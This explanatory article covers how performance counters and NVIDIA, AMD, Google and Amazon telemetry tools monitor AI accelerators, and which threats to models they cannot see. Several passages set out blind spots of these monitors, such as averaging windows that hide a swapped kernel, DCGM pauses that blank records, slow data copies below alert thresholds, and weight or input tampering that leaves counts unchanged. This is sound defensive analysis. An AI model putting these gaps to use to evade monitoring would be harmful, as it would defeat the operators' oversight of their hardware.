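# Hardware performance counters for monitoring AI accelerators: what they record and which AI-specific threats they miss

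## How performance counters work

A performance counter is a register in a chip that counts how often a chosen event occurs, such as a completed instruction or a failed look-up in a cache. *CounterPoint* (Lindsay, Khandelwal et al., 2026) dates the first ones to the 1980s, in DEC's VAX computers and early RISC processors. Engineers used them to find out why programs ran slowly, and performance tuning is still their main use. Intel describes the values on its current processors as approximate and useful as relative guides for tuning software.

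Security researchers later began using the same registers to detect attacks, because an attack makes a processor do unusual work, which can produce unusual counts. Foreman (2018), in *A Survey of Cyber Security Countermeasures Using Hardware Performance Counters*, gives three reasons for using the counters: they are already built into the processor, they add almost no overhead to the running program, and an attacker can't easily falsify them. Intel sells a product, Threat Detection Technology, that looks for ransomware and hidden cryptocurrency mining in processor counts.

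An AI accelerator is a chip built or adapted for neural network arithmetic, such as a data-center GPU (graphics processing unit) or Google's TPU (tensor processing unit). It also has performance counters, which mostly record general hardware events such as cycles, instructions, and memory traffic. How much an observer can learn from these counts about the neural network running on the chip depends a good deal on how the events are counted.

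### From a signal to a number

The performance monitoring unit (PMU) is the part of a chip that selects events and holds the counters. Its inputs are a large set of one-bit signals. envytools' *PCOUNTER*, unofficial documentation of older NVIDIA GPUs, describes a signal as a wire carrying 0 or 1 that the hardware samples every clock cycle. For example, a wire might carry a 1 whenever a particular unit is busy. Dividing the number of ones by the number of elapsed cycles gives the fraction of time the unit was busy, so 300 million ones in a billion cycles means 30%.

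On those GPUs, each region of the chip with its own clock has up to 256 signals, and a selector chooses the few that reach the counters. The selector can also combine four signals using a logical rule, so that a counter goes up only when, for example, one unit is busy and another is waiting. Each region does its own counting because a pulse that lasts one clock cycle can be lost when it passes into a region with a slower clock.

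The whole path is easier to follow in a simpler chip, such as CV32E40P, a small open-source processor with 16 countable events. One of these events is a taken conditional branch (a branch is an instruction that may jump to another place in the code). The OpenHW Foundation's *Performance Counters*, a chapter of the processor's manual, lists it as event number 9, so a programmer who wants to know how many conditional branches a program takes would count that event.

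1. Software sets bit 9 in the selector register that belongs to one of the counters.
2. Software switches that counter on. All counters are off after a reset, to save power.
3. The program runs. Each time the processor takes a branch, the signal for event 9 goes to 1 and an adder increases the counter by one.
4. Software reads the counter with an ordinary register instruction. The counter is 64 bits wide and the processor handles 32 at a time, so this takes two reads, and neither changes the value.

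The register's width determines how long it can count before it overflows and restarts from zero. Some older NVIDIA GPUs have 32-bit counters, which wrap around after about four seconds at a billion ticks per second. The counters in Intel's 2008 Nehalem processor are 48 bits wide and take 26 hours to wrap around at three billion ticks per second.

On Linux, few programs access these registers directly. The operating system programs the PMU for them, and a standard tool called perf displays the results. *A Centralized Performance Monitoring Architecture for Heterogeneous Multicore SoCs* (Jafri, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes separate sets of counters in GPUs, caches and memory controllers, each with its own programming interface. Software usually reads GPU counters through the vendor's profiling tools, such as NVIDIA's Nsight. To relate a count from the processor to one from the memory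 controller, a user has to read them one after the other, at slightly different moments.

### Counting and sampling on overflow

The simplest way to use a counter is to let it run, read it twice and subtract. A monitor does this repeatedly, and each difference is the number of events in one sampling window, the interval over which events are added up or averaged to give one reading. Jafri and colleagues note that the shortest interval perf offers for these periodic readings is one millisecond. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second completes 1.5 million cycles in that time, and the reading does not show the order of events within the window. Reading more often also adds overhead, and when the monitor runs on the processor it monitors, its own work disturbs the counts.

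A total also doesn't show which part of a program caused the events. Sampling on overflow is designed to show that. Intel's programming guide for Nehalem describes loading the counter with a large negative number before it starts. To take one sample for every million cache misses, software sets the counter to minus one million. After a million misses the counter reaches zero and overflows, which triggers an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor stop its current work and run a short handler routine. The handler records which instruction the program had reached, reloads the counter and lets the program continue. After some thousands of samples, the places recorded most often are where most of the misses occur.

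Designs handle counter overflow differently. In the open RISC-V processor standard, the *"Sscofpmf" Extension for Count Overflow and Mode-Based Filtering* specifies that an overflow sets a flag and raises an interrupt. The counter wraps around and keeps counting so that no events are missed. The flag blocks further interrupts from that counter until software resets it.

The location that the handler records is slightly off because the processor executes more instructions before the interrupt takes effect. Engineers call this skid. It can amount to several dozen instructions or more, according to the perf wiki's tutorial *Linux kernel profiling with perf*. Skid is seldom more than a nuisance for tuning, since the recorded location is still close to the correct one.

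### Why a chip counts only a few events at once

Modern Intel and AMD processors offer thousands of countable events, more than ten times as many as in 2009, but according to Lindsay and colleagues, a chip can typically count only 4 to 8 at a time. *BayesPerf* (Banerjee and Kalbarczyk, 2021) compares two versions of Intel's Haswell processor, one with 400 programmable events and the other with 1,623. Both have eleven counters per core. Three are fixed, so each can count only one basic event, and software can choose which events the other eight count.

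Processors have far fewer counters than events to count because each counter needs its own circuitry. In CV32E40P, each additional counter takes an adder and 80 flip-flops (circuits that store one bit): 64 for the count, 15 for the selector and one for the on-off switch. A separate 64-bit register for every one of Haswell's 1,623 events would take more than 100,000 flip-flops in each core, not including adders or wiring, and most customers never read these counts. Banerjee and Kalbarczyk don't expect the shortage to end, because every added counter makes the chip more complex and the makers of commercial processors have other priorities.

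When someone asks for more events than there are counters, the operating system makes the events take turns. It counts one set for a few milliseconds, swaps in the next set, and goes round the list. Each event has then had a counter for only part of the time, and perf scales the result up:

estimate = raw count × time enabled / time running

Time enabled is how long the user wanted the event counted, and time running is how long it had a counter. For example, if a monitor is set to count memory reads for 100 milliseconds, but the event has a counter for only 25 milliseconds and the counter records 1,200,000 reads, the estimated total is 1,200,000 × 100 / 25 = 4,800,000.

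The estimate is correct if the program read memory at a constant rate. If it did all its reading in the 25 milliseconds that the counter covered, the true count is 1,200,000 and the estimate is four times too high. An undercount matters more to someone looking for an attack, because a ten-millisecond burst of reads that falls in the other 75 milliseconds adds nothing to the estimate.

The error from sharing counters depends on the program and on the number of events that share them. In an example on the perf wiki, a program only runs an empty loop and each event is on a counter for about three quarters of the time. The scaled cycle counts were roughly 0.1% below those from a run without sharing. Banerjee and Kalbarczyk had 35 events share the counters of an Intel processor and found an average error of 58% when they compared the readings with those from runs that counted four events at a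 time. Some of that is ordinary variation between runs, because the two sets of readings came from separate runs that the researchers had to align with a matching procedure. Monitoring 35 events is not excessive, since a single summary figure that Intel defines, the share of a core's capacity lost to waiting on later stages, takes 16 counters to compute.

Software can recover some of the lost accuracy by using the relations between counts. For instance, traffic to main memory should roughly equal the number of cache misses times the size of a cache line, plus any data that other devices transfer directly. If one of these numbers is doubtful, the others limit its plausible values. BayesPerf cut the average error from 40.1% to 7.6% by combining many such relations. The method needs detailed knowledge of the chip, which Intel and IBM publish for their processors.

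Users can also group related events. The operating system puts a group on the counters as a unit or not at all, according to *perf_event_open(2)*, the Linux man-pages reference for the system call behind perf. The events in a group are therefore counted over the same instructions, so the ratio of one count to another is meaningful.

### The usual processor events

Nearly every processor can count the same small set of events. The remarks in the right-hand column come mostly from the Linux man-pages and the perf wiki.

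| Event | What it counts | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles | Clock ticks while the processor is active | The clock speeds up, slows down and stops when idle, so cycles don't measure time |
| Retired instructions | Instructions that the processor completed and whose results it kept | Hardware interrupts can affect the count |
| Branch misses | Branches whose outcome the processor guessed wrongly | Most useful as a share of all branches |
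| Cache references | Look-ups in a cache, usually the last one before main memory | On some chips this includes data fetched in advance |
| Cache misses | Look-ups that did not find the data | Which cache it refers to depends on the chip |

A processor guesses which way a branch will go and starts on the instructions that follow. If the guess is wrong, it discards that work, so the table lists retired instructions, whose results were kept, rather than all instructions started. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. On a cache miss, the data isn't there and the processor has to fetch it from slower memory.

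Engineers and people who look for attacks mostly read these events as ratios, such as instructions per cycle or misses per look-up. Foreman describes SIGDROP, a detector for return-oriented programming, in which an attacker strings together fragments of a program's own code. Each fragment ends in a return instruction, and the processor mispredicts nearly all of these returns because no matching call came before them. The fragments are also short, mostly under six instructions. SIGDROP therefore raises an alarm when almost every return is mispredicted and very few instructions separate the mispredictions. An attacker who managed with longer fragments could avoid meeting the second condition.

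Outside the common set, a counter's name can be misleading. Lindsay and colleagues studied how Intel's Haswell processors translate a program's memory addresses into physical ones. Researchers had long assumed that misses in a certain small cache could not outnumber the full translations that follow them, but the measured counts showed more misses than translations. The processor probably merges some translations and abandons others, which Intel had not documented. Jafri and colleagues report that counters often have no documentation, and that the source code of perf may be the only place to find out what a counter does.

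### Sensors and memory error counts

Operators of AI accelerators usually collect performance counters together with readings of power, temperature, clock speed and error counts. These regular readings from a running device, including the counter values, are called telemetry. A counter adds up discrete events, and two runs of the same simple program can give nearly the same total. A power or temperature sensor measures a physical quantity, which depends on the cooling, the room and the individual chip as well as on the program. Temperature also lags behind the work that causes it, so a short burst of activity may hardly register.

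Some readings that look like counts come from polling. envytools' *Idle counters* describes a controller inside NVIDIA GPUs that adjusts clock speeds based on how busy each unit is. The controller checks each unit's busy signal at intervals instead of using up performance counters, so the accuracy of the reading depends on how often it checks.

Memory error counts rely on extra check bits, which server memory and the memory of most data-center GPUs store with the data. The hardware can use these bits to repair a single wrong bit and detect many larger errors, and it counts both. The count leaves out errors that the check bits do not cover or cannot detect. Engineers call such an error silent data corruption if it changes a result without stopping the program. Alonso, Andreu and colleagues (2024), in *Security and RAS in the Computing Continuum*, simulated permanent faults in a processor's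 first-level data cache without check bits. Depending on the program and the type of processor, between 4% and 71% of the faults led to a wrong output with no crash or warning. The researchers point out that check bits would lower those figures considerably.

### A GPU, and how a layer runs on it

A GPU consists of many identical processing blocks, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors; a large data-center GPU has more than a hundred. Each multiprocessor has ordinary arithmetic units, a small cache, and matrix units (NVIDIA's tensor cores), which multiply small blocks of numbers in one operation. All the multiprocessors share a larger cache. The device memory, tens or hundreds of gigabytes mounted next to the chip, holds the model's weights and the data being processed. An ordinary processor, called the host, copies data into this memory and launches programs on the GPU. Google's TPUs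 have a few very large matrix units instead of many small ones, but their division into arithmetic units, on-chip memory and device memory is similar.

A kernel is a program that the host launches on a GPU, and is unrelated to an operating system kernel. A neural network is a sequence of layers, and most of the work in a layer is tensor operations, which are arithmetic on arrays of numbers, chiefly matrix multiplication. For example, a layer that turns 4,096 input values into 4,096 output values, and handles 512 inputs together, multiplies a 4,096 × 4,096 array of weights by a 4,096 × 512 array of inputs. This takes about 8.6 billion multiplications and as many additions. The kernel divides the output into tiles, for example 128 tiles of 128 × 128 values, and the GPU distributes them among its multiprocessors. Each multiprocessor fetches the weights and inputs for its tile, feeds them through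 the matrix units and writes the result back to memory.

A layer usually has further steps, such as adding a constant to each output and replacing negative values with zero. The resulting values are the layer's activations. These steps may run as separate kernels, or the software may fuse them into the multiplication kernel to reduce memory reads and writes. So a layer can appear as one kernel or several, and a software update can change the sequence of kernels that the same model produces.

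The sizes of the arrays alone determine the number of multiplications, 8.6 billion. A standard kernel performs all of them whether the inputs are photographs, noise or zeros.

Like CPUs, GPUs have few counters. NVIDIA's *Kernel Profiling Guide* explains that the profiler may have to run a kernel several times because it can't collect every measurement in one pass. An engineer can repeat a kernel at will, but replaying every kernel of a live service would multiply the compute it uses. In practice, a monitor can therefore use only a few readings that fit into one pass.

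Some of the relevant counters are outside the GPU's arithmetic blocks. For a recent NVIDIA chip, the Linux kernel documentation's *NVIDIA Tegra410 SoC Uncore Performance Monitoring Unit (PMU)* lists separate monitoring units for the shared cache and for the links that carry data to other devices. A monitor would use the traffic on those links to detect, for instance, a large copy leaving the machine.

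### Threats to a model on an accelerator

Most of the attacks in Foreman's survey make a processor execute unusual sequences of instructions or access memory in unusual patterns. Some threats to AI systems do the same, but others work through a model's inputs or stored values without changing the program.

An adversarial input is one altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer, such as a photograph with faint noise that makes the model mislabel it. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model, usually during training, that stays hidden until an input contains a particular trigger.

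In a bit-flip attack, an attacker changes individual bits of a model's stored weights to damage the model or redirect its behaviour. One method, rowhammer, accesses the same rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. In kernel tampering, an attacker alters or replaces a program that runs on the accelerator so that it computes something else or does extra work alongside its normal task.

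Model theft is copying a model's weights or design without permission, either directly or by reconstructing them from outside. Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2018), in *How Secure are Deep Learning Algorithms from Side-Channel based Reverse Engineering?*, point to several indirect attacks that recover a network's parameters from side channels (physical or timing traces that a computation leaves behind). Unauthorised use is running work on an accelerator that its owner or the applicable rules do not allow, such as mining cryptocurrency on a stolen account or training a model on machines rented for another purpose.

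## Choosing what to read on an AI accelerator

NVIDIA's tools read a GPU at several levels of detail. The command nvidia-smi shows the state of the whole device, such as how busy it is, how much memory is in use and how hot it is. Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which operators run on a cluster's servers, adds averages from the performance counters. The CUDA Profiling Tools Interface (CUPTI), part of NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, can measure a single kernel. nvidia-smi and DCGM run outside the monitored program and barely slow it down. Most of CUPTI has to run inside the program it measures, and some of its measurements make the program wait or repeat work.

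### Status values from nvidia-smi

GPU utilisation is the number most people look at in nvidia-smi. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025), which documents the library behind the command, defines it as the share of the past sample period during which at least one kernel was running. The sample period is between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product.

This definition doesn't account for how much of the GPU a kernel uses. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs have 132 multiprocessors. If a small kernel keeps one busy for the whole period, utilisation is 100%, although the other 131 are idle. Utilisation can also stay high while a program is stalled or waiting to synchronise, according to the *DCGM Metrics Reference*, which documents the GPU dashboard at Harvard's Kempner Institute.

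A second figure, memory utilisation, is the share of time the GPU was reading or writing device memory. It's easy to mistake for the amount of memory in use, which nvidia-smi reports separately.

nvidia-smi prints its values once unless the user asks it to repeat. The manual page Arch Linux's *nvidia smi.1* gives five seconds as the default interval for repeats, and users can set a shorter one in milliseconds. Asking every 10 milliseconds doesn't make the utilisation figure any finer, because each value still covers at least a sixth of a second.

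These values can show that a supposedly idle GPU is working, or that its memory holds far more than the expected model needs. They are much less useful on a busy GPU, because a second program sharing the device can't raise utilisation that is already at 100%.

### What the DCGM metrics mean

DCGM sets up the GPU's performance counters and turns the counts into averages over a sampling window. By default it gives one reading a second, and the shortest interval allowed is 100 milliseconds, according to NVIDIA's *Profiling*, a chapter of the DCGM manual. When NVIDIA ran its load generator on an A100, a data-center GPU, the matrix units performed about 253 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the 4,096 × 4,096 layer described earlier, with its 17 billion multiplications and additions, would take about 70 microseconds, so the shortest DCGM window would average over more than a thousand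 such layers.

**Multiprocessor activity** (NVIDIA's "SM activity") is the fraction of time in which a multiprocessor had at least one active warp, averaged over all multiprocessors. A warp is a group of 32 threads that execute the same instruction together. In the example of the small kernel on a Hopper GPU, this metric would read 1/132, or less than 1%, while nvidia-smi shows 100%. A high value doesn't prove that the GPU is computing anything, since a warp that is waiting for data also counts as active. A middling value doesn't show how the work is spread, since a kernel gives 0.2 whether it occupies a fifth of the multiprocessors for the whole window or all of them for a fifth of the window. NVIDIA says that effective use of a GPU requires at least 0.8, but this is advice about efficiency, and many legitimate programs run below it.

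**Occupancy** is the number of warps present on the multiprocessors, as a fraction of the maximum they can hold. It depends on the kernel's code, including how many threads it groups together and how many registers each thread needs. High occupancy tends to help kernels limited by memory speed, but it is a poor guide to the efficiency of kernels limited by arithmetic. A monitor could watch for occupancy changing while multiprocessor activity stays the same, which probably means the GPU is running different kernels, although a routine library update could be the reason.

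**Tensor activity** is the fraction of cycles in which the tensor pipe, the path that feeds instructions to the matrix units, was active. A value of 1 means that the multiprocessors issued a tensor instruction every other cycle throughout the window. Like multiprocessor activity, it is ambiguous, since 0.2 can mean that a few multiprocessors were working at the full rate or that all of them were working occasionally. A value near zero is suspicious on a GPU that should be serving a large model, because such a model does most of its arithmetic in the matrix units. A high value shows that the GPU is multiplying matrices, as it would for any large neural network.

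On supported GPUs, DCGM divides tensor activity by number format. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*, the catalogue of DCGM readings, has separate entries for half-precision, integer and double-precision matrix arithmetic, and the Kempner Institute also lists one for 8-bit floating-point numbers. If a server switched from a 16-bit model to an 8-bit integer version, these readings would change even if total tensor activity stayed the same. DCGM also reports how busy the ordinary arithmetic pipes are, which is relevant to workloads such as cryptocurrency mining that rely mostly on integer arithmetic outside the matrix units.

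**Memory activity** is the fraction of cycles in which device memory was sending or receiving data. In practice it peaks at about 0.8, so a reading of 0.78 is close to the limit. It can be low while the GPU is working hard. During NVIDIA's test on the A100, tensor activity was about 0.93 and memory activity stayed at 0.000, presumably because the test kept reusing a small amount of data that fitted on the chip, whereas a real model has to fetch its weights from memory. An operator can run the same load generator before trusting the readings, to check that they respond as they should.

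**Link traffic** is the data moving over NVLink, which joins GPUs to each other, and PCIe, which joins a GPU to the host. DCGM reports bytes per second on each, separately for sending and receiving, from the GPU's point of view, so copying weights from device memory to the host appears as PCIe transmit traffic. Like the other metrics, these rates are averages, so a gigabyte sent in one burst gives the same one-second reading as a gigabyte sent evenly over that second. The Kempner Institute's dashboard labels a job as dominated by data movement once PCIe traffic reaches 1 GB per second. An attacker copying data at a hundredth of that rate would be far below this threshold.

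PCIe figures include packet headers as well as data. In NVIDIA's DCGM documentation, the chapter on profiling says NVLink figures exclude headers, but the catalogue says they include them. The difference hardly matters to a monitor that compares a GPU with its own past readings, but it matters more when calculating how much data has left the device.

### Gaps and false zeros in DCGM

DCGM can't read every combination of metrics at once. On a V100, NVIDIA's data-center GPU from the Volta generation, it can't read multiprocessor activity or occupancy together with tensor activity. On a T4, a smaller GPU from the next generation, it can read all three together, along with single-precision activity, memory activity and PCIe traffic. To also read half-precision and double-precision activity on the T4, it has to alternate between them and that first set. Before choosing metrics, an operator can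 run a command that lists the compatible groups for each GPU.

If a user requests metrics that cannot be collected together, DCGM alternates between groups of metrics and estimates each one from part of the time, as perf does on a CPU. If the user also requests frequent readings, some values come back as zero because DCGM has not yet reached their group. If a detector treats these zeros as real measurements, the GPU will appear to stop and start repeatedly. Choosing metrics that fit into one group avoids the problem but reduces the number of metrics monitored.

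Some of NVIDIA's developer tools, including profilers such as Nsight, need the same counters as DCGM, so NVIDIA advises engineers to pause DCGM while they use a profiler. The pause blanks the metrics for every GPU that the DCGM instance manages. An engineer who profiles one slow kernel for ten minutes therefore also leaves a ten-minute gap in the record of the neighbouring GPUs. An attacker with the right permissions could create the same gap on purpose, so a security monitor should log each pause and match it to a known piece of work.

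Newer versions of DCGM also offer running totals, including cycles elapsed, cycles with an active warp and cycles with an active tensor pipe. A monitor can subtract one total from the next, as with an ordinary counter. If one reading arrives late, the next difference still includes the missing cycles, but the monitor can't tell when they occurred within the longer window.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature splits some GPUs into as many as seven partitions, each with its own multiprocessors and memory. When several customers share a GPU this way, DCGM can report metrics for each partition as well as the device average, so one customer's heavy use doesn't obscure another's light use.

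DCGM collects temperatures, power, clock speeds and error counts too. It counts one-bit and two-bit memory errors separately, and records whether they occurred in a cache, the registers or device memory. It also counts the memory rows that the GPU has replaced with spares after errors. For someone worried about rowhammer, a burst of errors in device memory is more relevant than the same number in a cache, since rowhammer works on device memory.

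### What the kernel-level events cover

CUPTI can read events that DCGM includes only in averages or leaves out. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams et al., 2025) used it to compare running kernels with reference traces (counter values recorded during trusted runs). The following table groups the 82 events the paper lists for NVIDIA's Volta generation by what they count.

| Part of the GPU | What the events count |
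|---|---|
| Multiprocessors | Elapsed and active cycles, instructions issued and executed, warps launched |
| Matrix units | Cycles in which the tensor pipe was active |
| Other arithmetic units | Instructions sent to the single-precision and half-precision pipes |
| Shared cache | Reads, writes and misses, with separate events for texture data |
| Device memory | Blocks of data read and written |
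| Memory instructions in the program | Loads, stores, atomic operations and conflicts between threads |
| PCIe link | Activity in each direction |
| Software triggers | Signals that a program raises itself, to mark a point in its own code |

An atomic operation reads and changes a memory location in one step, so no other thread can interfere. Almusaddar and colleagues used these operations to mark where one layer ended and the next began. They ran a tiny extra kernel before and after each kernel they wanted to check, and each extra kernel caused a spike in atomic operations.

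Only four of the 82 events cover the matrix units, and all four count active cycles. They show how long a matrix multiplication kept the units busy, but two multiplications of the same size give nearly the same count whichever weights they use.

Events also differ in how many readings they give per sample, which limits which ones a monitor can collect together. On a V100, the event for executed instructions gives 80 readings, one for each multiprocessor, while the event for reads from device memory gives 16, each covering a group of five multiprocessors. Almusaddar and colleagues found that CUPTI can collect events together only if they have the same number of readings, so these two can't share a group. The researchers used instructions, loads, stores and atomic operations to check for altered kernels, and a separate set of cache and device-memory events to check for memory attacks. A monitor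 checking a single V100 for both would have to alternate between the two sets, leaving each unrecorded part of the time.

CUPTI has no fixed sampling interval in this mode. A host thread reads the counters in a loop while the kernel runs, and the rate depends on which events it reads. For some fast kernels the researchers got fewer than 20 readings per run, which is far more detail than DCGM offers but sometimes too little for a reliable comparison. They also report that measuring slows the program, enough to distort the behaviour of very short kernels, and that kernels running at the same time can disturb each other's counts.

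A more serious restriction for security is that this interface can measure only the kernels in its own context, which is the memory and state that one program holds on the GPU. The owner of a model can build the profiler into the program that serves it and check for tampering. A cloud operator can't use it to monitor a customer's program unless the customer cooperates, and someone mining cryptocurrency on a stolen account has no reason to cooperate.

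### The current replacements

Software that uses these events no longer works with NVIDIA's current toolkit, CUDA 13.3. According to the CUPTI *Release Notes*, NVIDIA deprecated the event interface in CUDA 12.8 and dropped it in CUDA 13.0, where every call to it returns an error. Almusaddar and colleagues used versions 12.2 and 12.3, so anyone repeating their method has to use an old toolkit or rewrite the data collection code.

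NVIDIA recommends range profiling as the replacement. NVIDIA's *Usage*, a chapter of the CUPTI manual, describes two ways to use it. In the first, CUPTI treats each kernel as a range and returns separate results for it. The GPU must finish one kernel before the next starts, which slows the program and can make it hang if two kernels depend on each other. In the second, the programmer marks a range that contains several kernels. These kernels can overlap as usual, but CUPTI returns one total for the whole range.

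Some metrics need the repeated runs described earlier, which are impractical on a live service. CUPTI restores the contents of memory before each repeat, and the combined result is wrong if the runs do different work.

PM sampling, which NVIDIA added in CUDA 12.6, reads the performance monitors at regular intervals and stores the samples in a buffer with start and end times. It never repeats a kernel and can only collect sets of metrics that fit in a single pass. NVIDIA's *CUPTI PM Sampling API* lets the user set the interval in nanoseconds or clock cycles, but the A100's chip and the older Turing generation support only clock cycles. Because the clock speed varies, equal numbers of cycles can take different amounts of time, so samples from two runs of the same model may have to be aligned in time before a detector can compare them.

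PM sampling looks like the most suitable CUPTI interface for a detector that runs continuously. It can sample much faster than DCGM and does not make kernels wait for each other. However, a detector that reads the sample buffer too slowly loses data. When the buffer is full, CUPTI either keeps the oldest samples and reports an overflow or, on newer GPUs, overwrites them with the latest ones.

CUPTI can return the sum, average, minimum or maximum of a count over all units. This choice matters for detecting small intrusions. If an unwanted kernel runs on one multiprocessor of an otherwise idle Hopper GPU, the average over 132 multiprocessors barely changes, while the maximum rises sharply.

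Program counter (PC) sampling records which instructions a program is running. The program counter is the register that holds the address of the current instruction. At fixed intervals, each multiprocessor picks one of its active warps at random and records that warp's current instruction and whether the warp is waiting. The interval can range from 32 to about 2.1 billion cycles, or roughly 20 nanoseconds to 1.4 seconds at 1.5 billion cycles per second. Very short intervals overflow the buffer and lose samples. Many samples together show where the program spends its time, but not when each instruction ran. In principle, instructions that belong to no known kernel would stand out.

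CUPTI can also keep activity records, which list each kernel and memory copy with its start and end time and don't need the performance counters. If a model's sequence of kernels is stable, a missing or extra entry is easier to interpret than a change in an instruction count. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs have hardware that makes the timestamps more accurate with little overhead, but it doesn't work on partitioned or virtual GPUs or with confidential computing (which encrypts a customer's work so the operator can't read it). These arrangements are common in rented data centers.

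CUPTI collects NVLink and PCIe metrics for the whole device and most others for a single context, and a user can't request both kinds in one session. DCGM can combine them on many GPUs, though at a slower rate. DCGM may therefore be better for checking whether a burst of outgoing data coincided with normal arithmetic, even though each of its readings is coarser.

### AMD, Google and Amazon

AMD's GPUs have performance monitoring units much like NVIDIA's. Developers read them through AMD's GPU Performance API, as Almusaddar and colleagues mention. The amd-smi command shows status values comparable to those in nvidia-smi. Event names and definitions differ between the two companies, so a reference trace from one company's GPU can't be used on the other's.

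Customers who rent TPUs through Google's cloud service can see how busy the matrix units are, how much memory is in use and how much of the memory bandwidth a job consumes. A separate profiler shows how long individual operations take. Much as with NVIDIA's tools, operators get coarse figures, while developers get detailed ones by running the profiler with their own program.

Amazon's Trainium chips come with a tool called neuron-monitor, which reports memory use and the utilisation of each core. It also counts errors during a model's runs, including numerical errors. The numerical error count depends on the values the model computes, but it rises only when the arithmetic has visibly broken down. A model that confidently mislabels a photograph produces ordinary values, so the count doesn't reveal the mistake.

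### What NVIDIA collects from whole fleets

Operators with thousands of GPUs need a way to gather the readings in one place. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service collects data through an agent that runs on each enrolled machine. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* gives a reason for collecting each item.

The agent records a description of the machine once and again when it changes. This covers serial numbers, network addresses, disks, and the versions of the operating system, drivers and GPU firmware. It also takes regular readings, mostly from DCGM:

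- clock speeds, temperatures, power and energy use, and time spent slowed down by heat or power limits
- memory in use, corrected and uncorrected memory errors, and replaced memory rows
- activity of the multiprocessors, matrix units, other arithmetic pipes and device memory
- traffic and errors on the NVLink and PCIe connections

The regular readings are meant to help run a data center economically. Memory errors show which GPUs to retire first, and tensor activity shows whether software is using the matrix units. Energy use shows which customers consume the most power, and power readings can feed into billing. Security comes up only in the description of the machine, for example where an outdated container runtime (the software that starts packaged programs on a server) or old firmware could be a weakness. NVIDIA doesn't state how often the agent takes its readings.

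The same data could still help with security. A sudden rise in corrected memory errors might come from a failing chip or from a rowhammer attack, and an operator who already collects the count can investigate without installing anything new. The data also shows unexpected activity at night. It lacks detail about individual kernels, so an operator who has only these averages is unlikely to notice if an attacker replaces one kernel with another that takes about as long and keeps the same units busy.

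### Whether any reading concerns the computed values

None of the NVIDIA readings above contains a weight, an activation or a model's output, but some vary with the data. A chip uses slightly more power when more of its bits change from one operation to the next, so multiplying random numbers uses more power than multiplying zeros. Counts also change when the data determine how much work there is, for example when a language model writes a longer answer. An error count rises if the hardware finds a flipped bit in memory, but the check does not test whether the stored number was sensible.

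| Tool | Example readings | Interval | What a reading covers | Records computed values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nvidia-smi | Utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature | 5 seconds by default when repeating; utilisation covers 1/6 to 1 second | Device | No, though power varies slightly with them |
| DCGM profiling metrics | Multiprocessor, tensor and memory activity; link traffic | 1 second by default, 100 ms at the shortest | Device or partition | No |
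| CUPTI events (before CUDA 13) | Instructions executed, tensor-pipe cycles, cache misses | As fast as the host can read them | One multiprocessor or a group, within one program | No |
| CUPTI range profiling | Instruction counts, cache hit rate, memory throughput | One result per range | One kernel or several | No |
| CUPTI PM sampling | Hardware metrics that fit into one pass | Set by the user in nanoseconds or clock cycles | Device | No |
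| CUPTI PC sampling | Current instruction, reason for waiting | 32 to 2.1 billion cycles | One warp per multiprocessor | No |
| CUPTI activity records | Start and end of kernels and memory copies | One record per kernel or copy | Kernel or copy | No |

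## Working out whether a threat would change any count

Rahaman, Chatterjee and Bhunia (2025), in *Runtime Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI Accelerators Using Performance Counters*, argue that ordinary performance counters are poorly suited to protecting AI accelerators because they record basic system-level metrics and miss tensor operations, layer details and AI-specific anomalies. They therefore propose SAMURAI, a design that adds new counters to the accelerator. They make this argument in their introduction, but none of their experiments tries ordinary counters on the attacks they use to test SAMURAI.

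Taken literally, part of the claim is wrong for current GPUs, since NVIDIA's tensor-pipe counts cover tensor operations and CUPTI's readings for single kernels often amount to readings for single layers. These counters don't record the numbers that the layers compute, so the claim should hold for a threat that changes only those numbers, but not for one that changes how much work the chip does. On some hardware, however, the numbers affect the amount of work, so changing them can also change the counts.

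### The same arithmetic for any input

Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices gives 4,096² output values. Each one takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the total is about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations. The contents of the matrices don't affect this total. Benchmark programs rely on this. For example, the code in Chillee, *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!*, calculates the number of operations from the matrix dimensions alone.

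Suppose one matrix holds a layer's weights and the other holds activations from a batch of photographs. Adversarial versions of the photographs have the same number of pixels, so the matrices keep their sizes. The kernel performs the same 137 billion operations, divides the output into the same tiles and moves the same number of bytes. The counts of instructions, tensor cycles and memory traffic should therefore match those for the original photographs, apart from the usual variation between runs. Altering the weights should not change these counts either, even if one weight goes from 0.02 to −40.

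Accelerators can work this way because they mostly follow a fixed schedule. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) explains that chips built for neural networks generally have no conditional branches in their instructions. On some microcontrollers, the time taken by ReLU, the step that replaces negative values with zero, depends on the value, but an accelerator can use a dedicated circuit that always takes the same number of cycles. Someone timing the chip then learns only coarse facts, such as how many cycles a whole layer took. The paper discusses attackers who want to steal data, but a defender reading the same signals has the same problem.

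An experiment on NVIDIA's A100 supports the argument. In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse multiplied 2,048 × 2,048 matrices filled with many different patterns, including random values, sorted values and many zeros. For a given number format, the average time per multiplication was the same to within about a microsecond. They didn't read instruction counts, but a kernel that did much less work for some patterns would normally finish sooner.

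Reading the counters more often doesn't help with this problem, because a count taken after every kernel is still the same for a clean photograph and an altered one.

### How averaging hides a single layer

Some threats do change the amount of work, but by too little to notice in an average. For example, a model with 80 layers that takes 20 milliseconds per step spends 0.25 milliseconds on each layer. DCGM's shortest sampling window, 100 milliseconds, covers 400 layer executions. If one of them takes 10% longer, it adds 0.025 milliseconds, which is 0.025% of that window and 0.0025% of DCGM's default one-second window.

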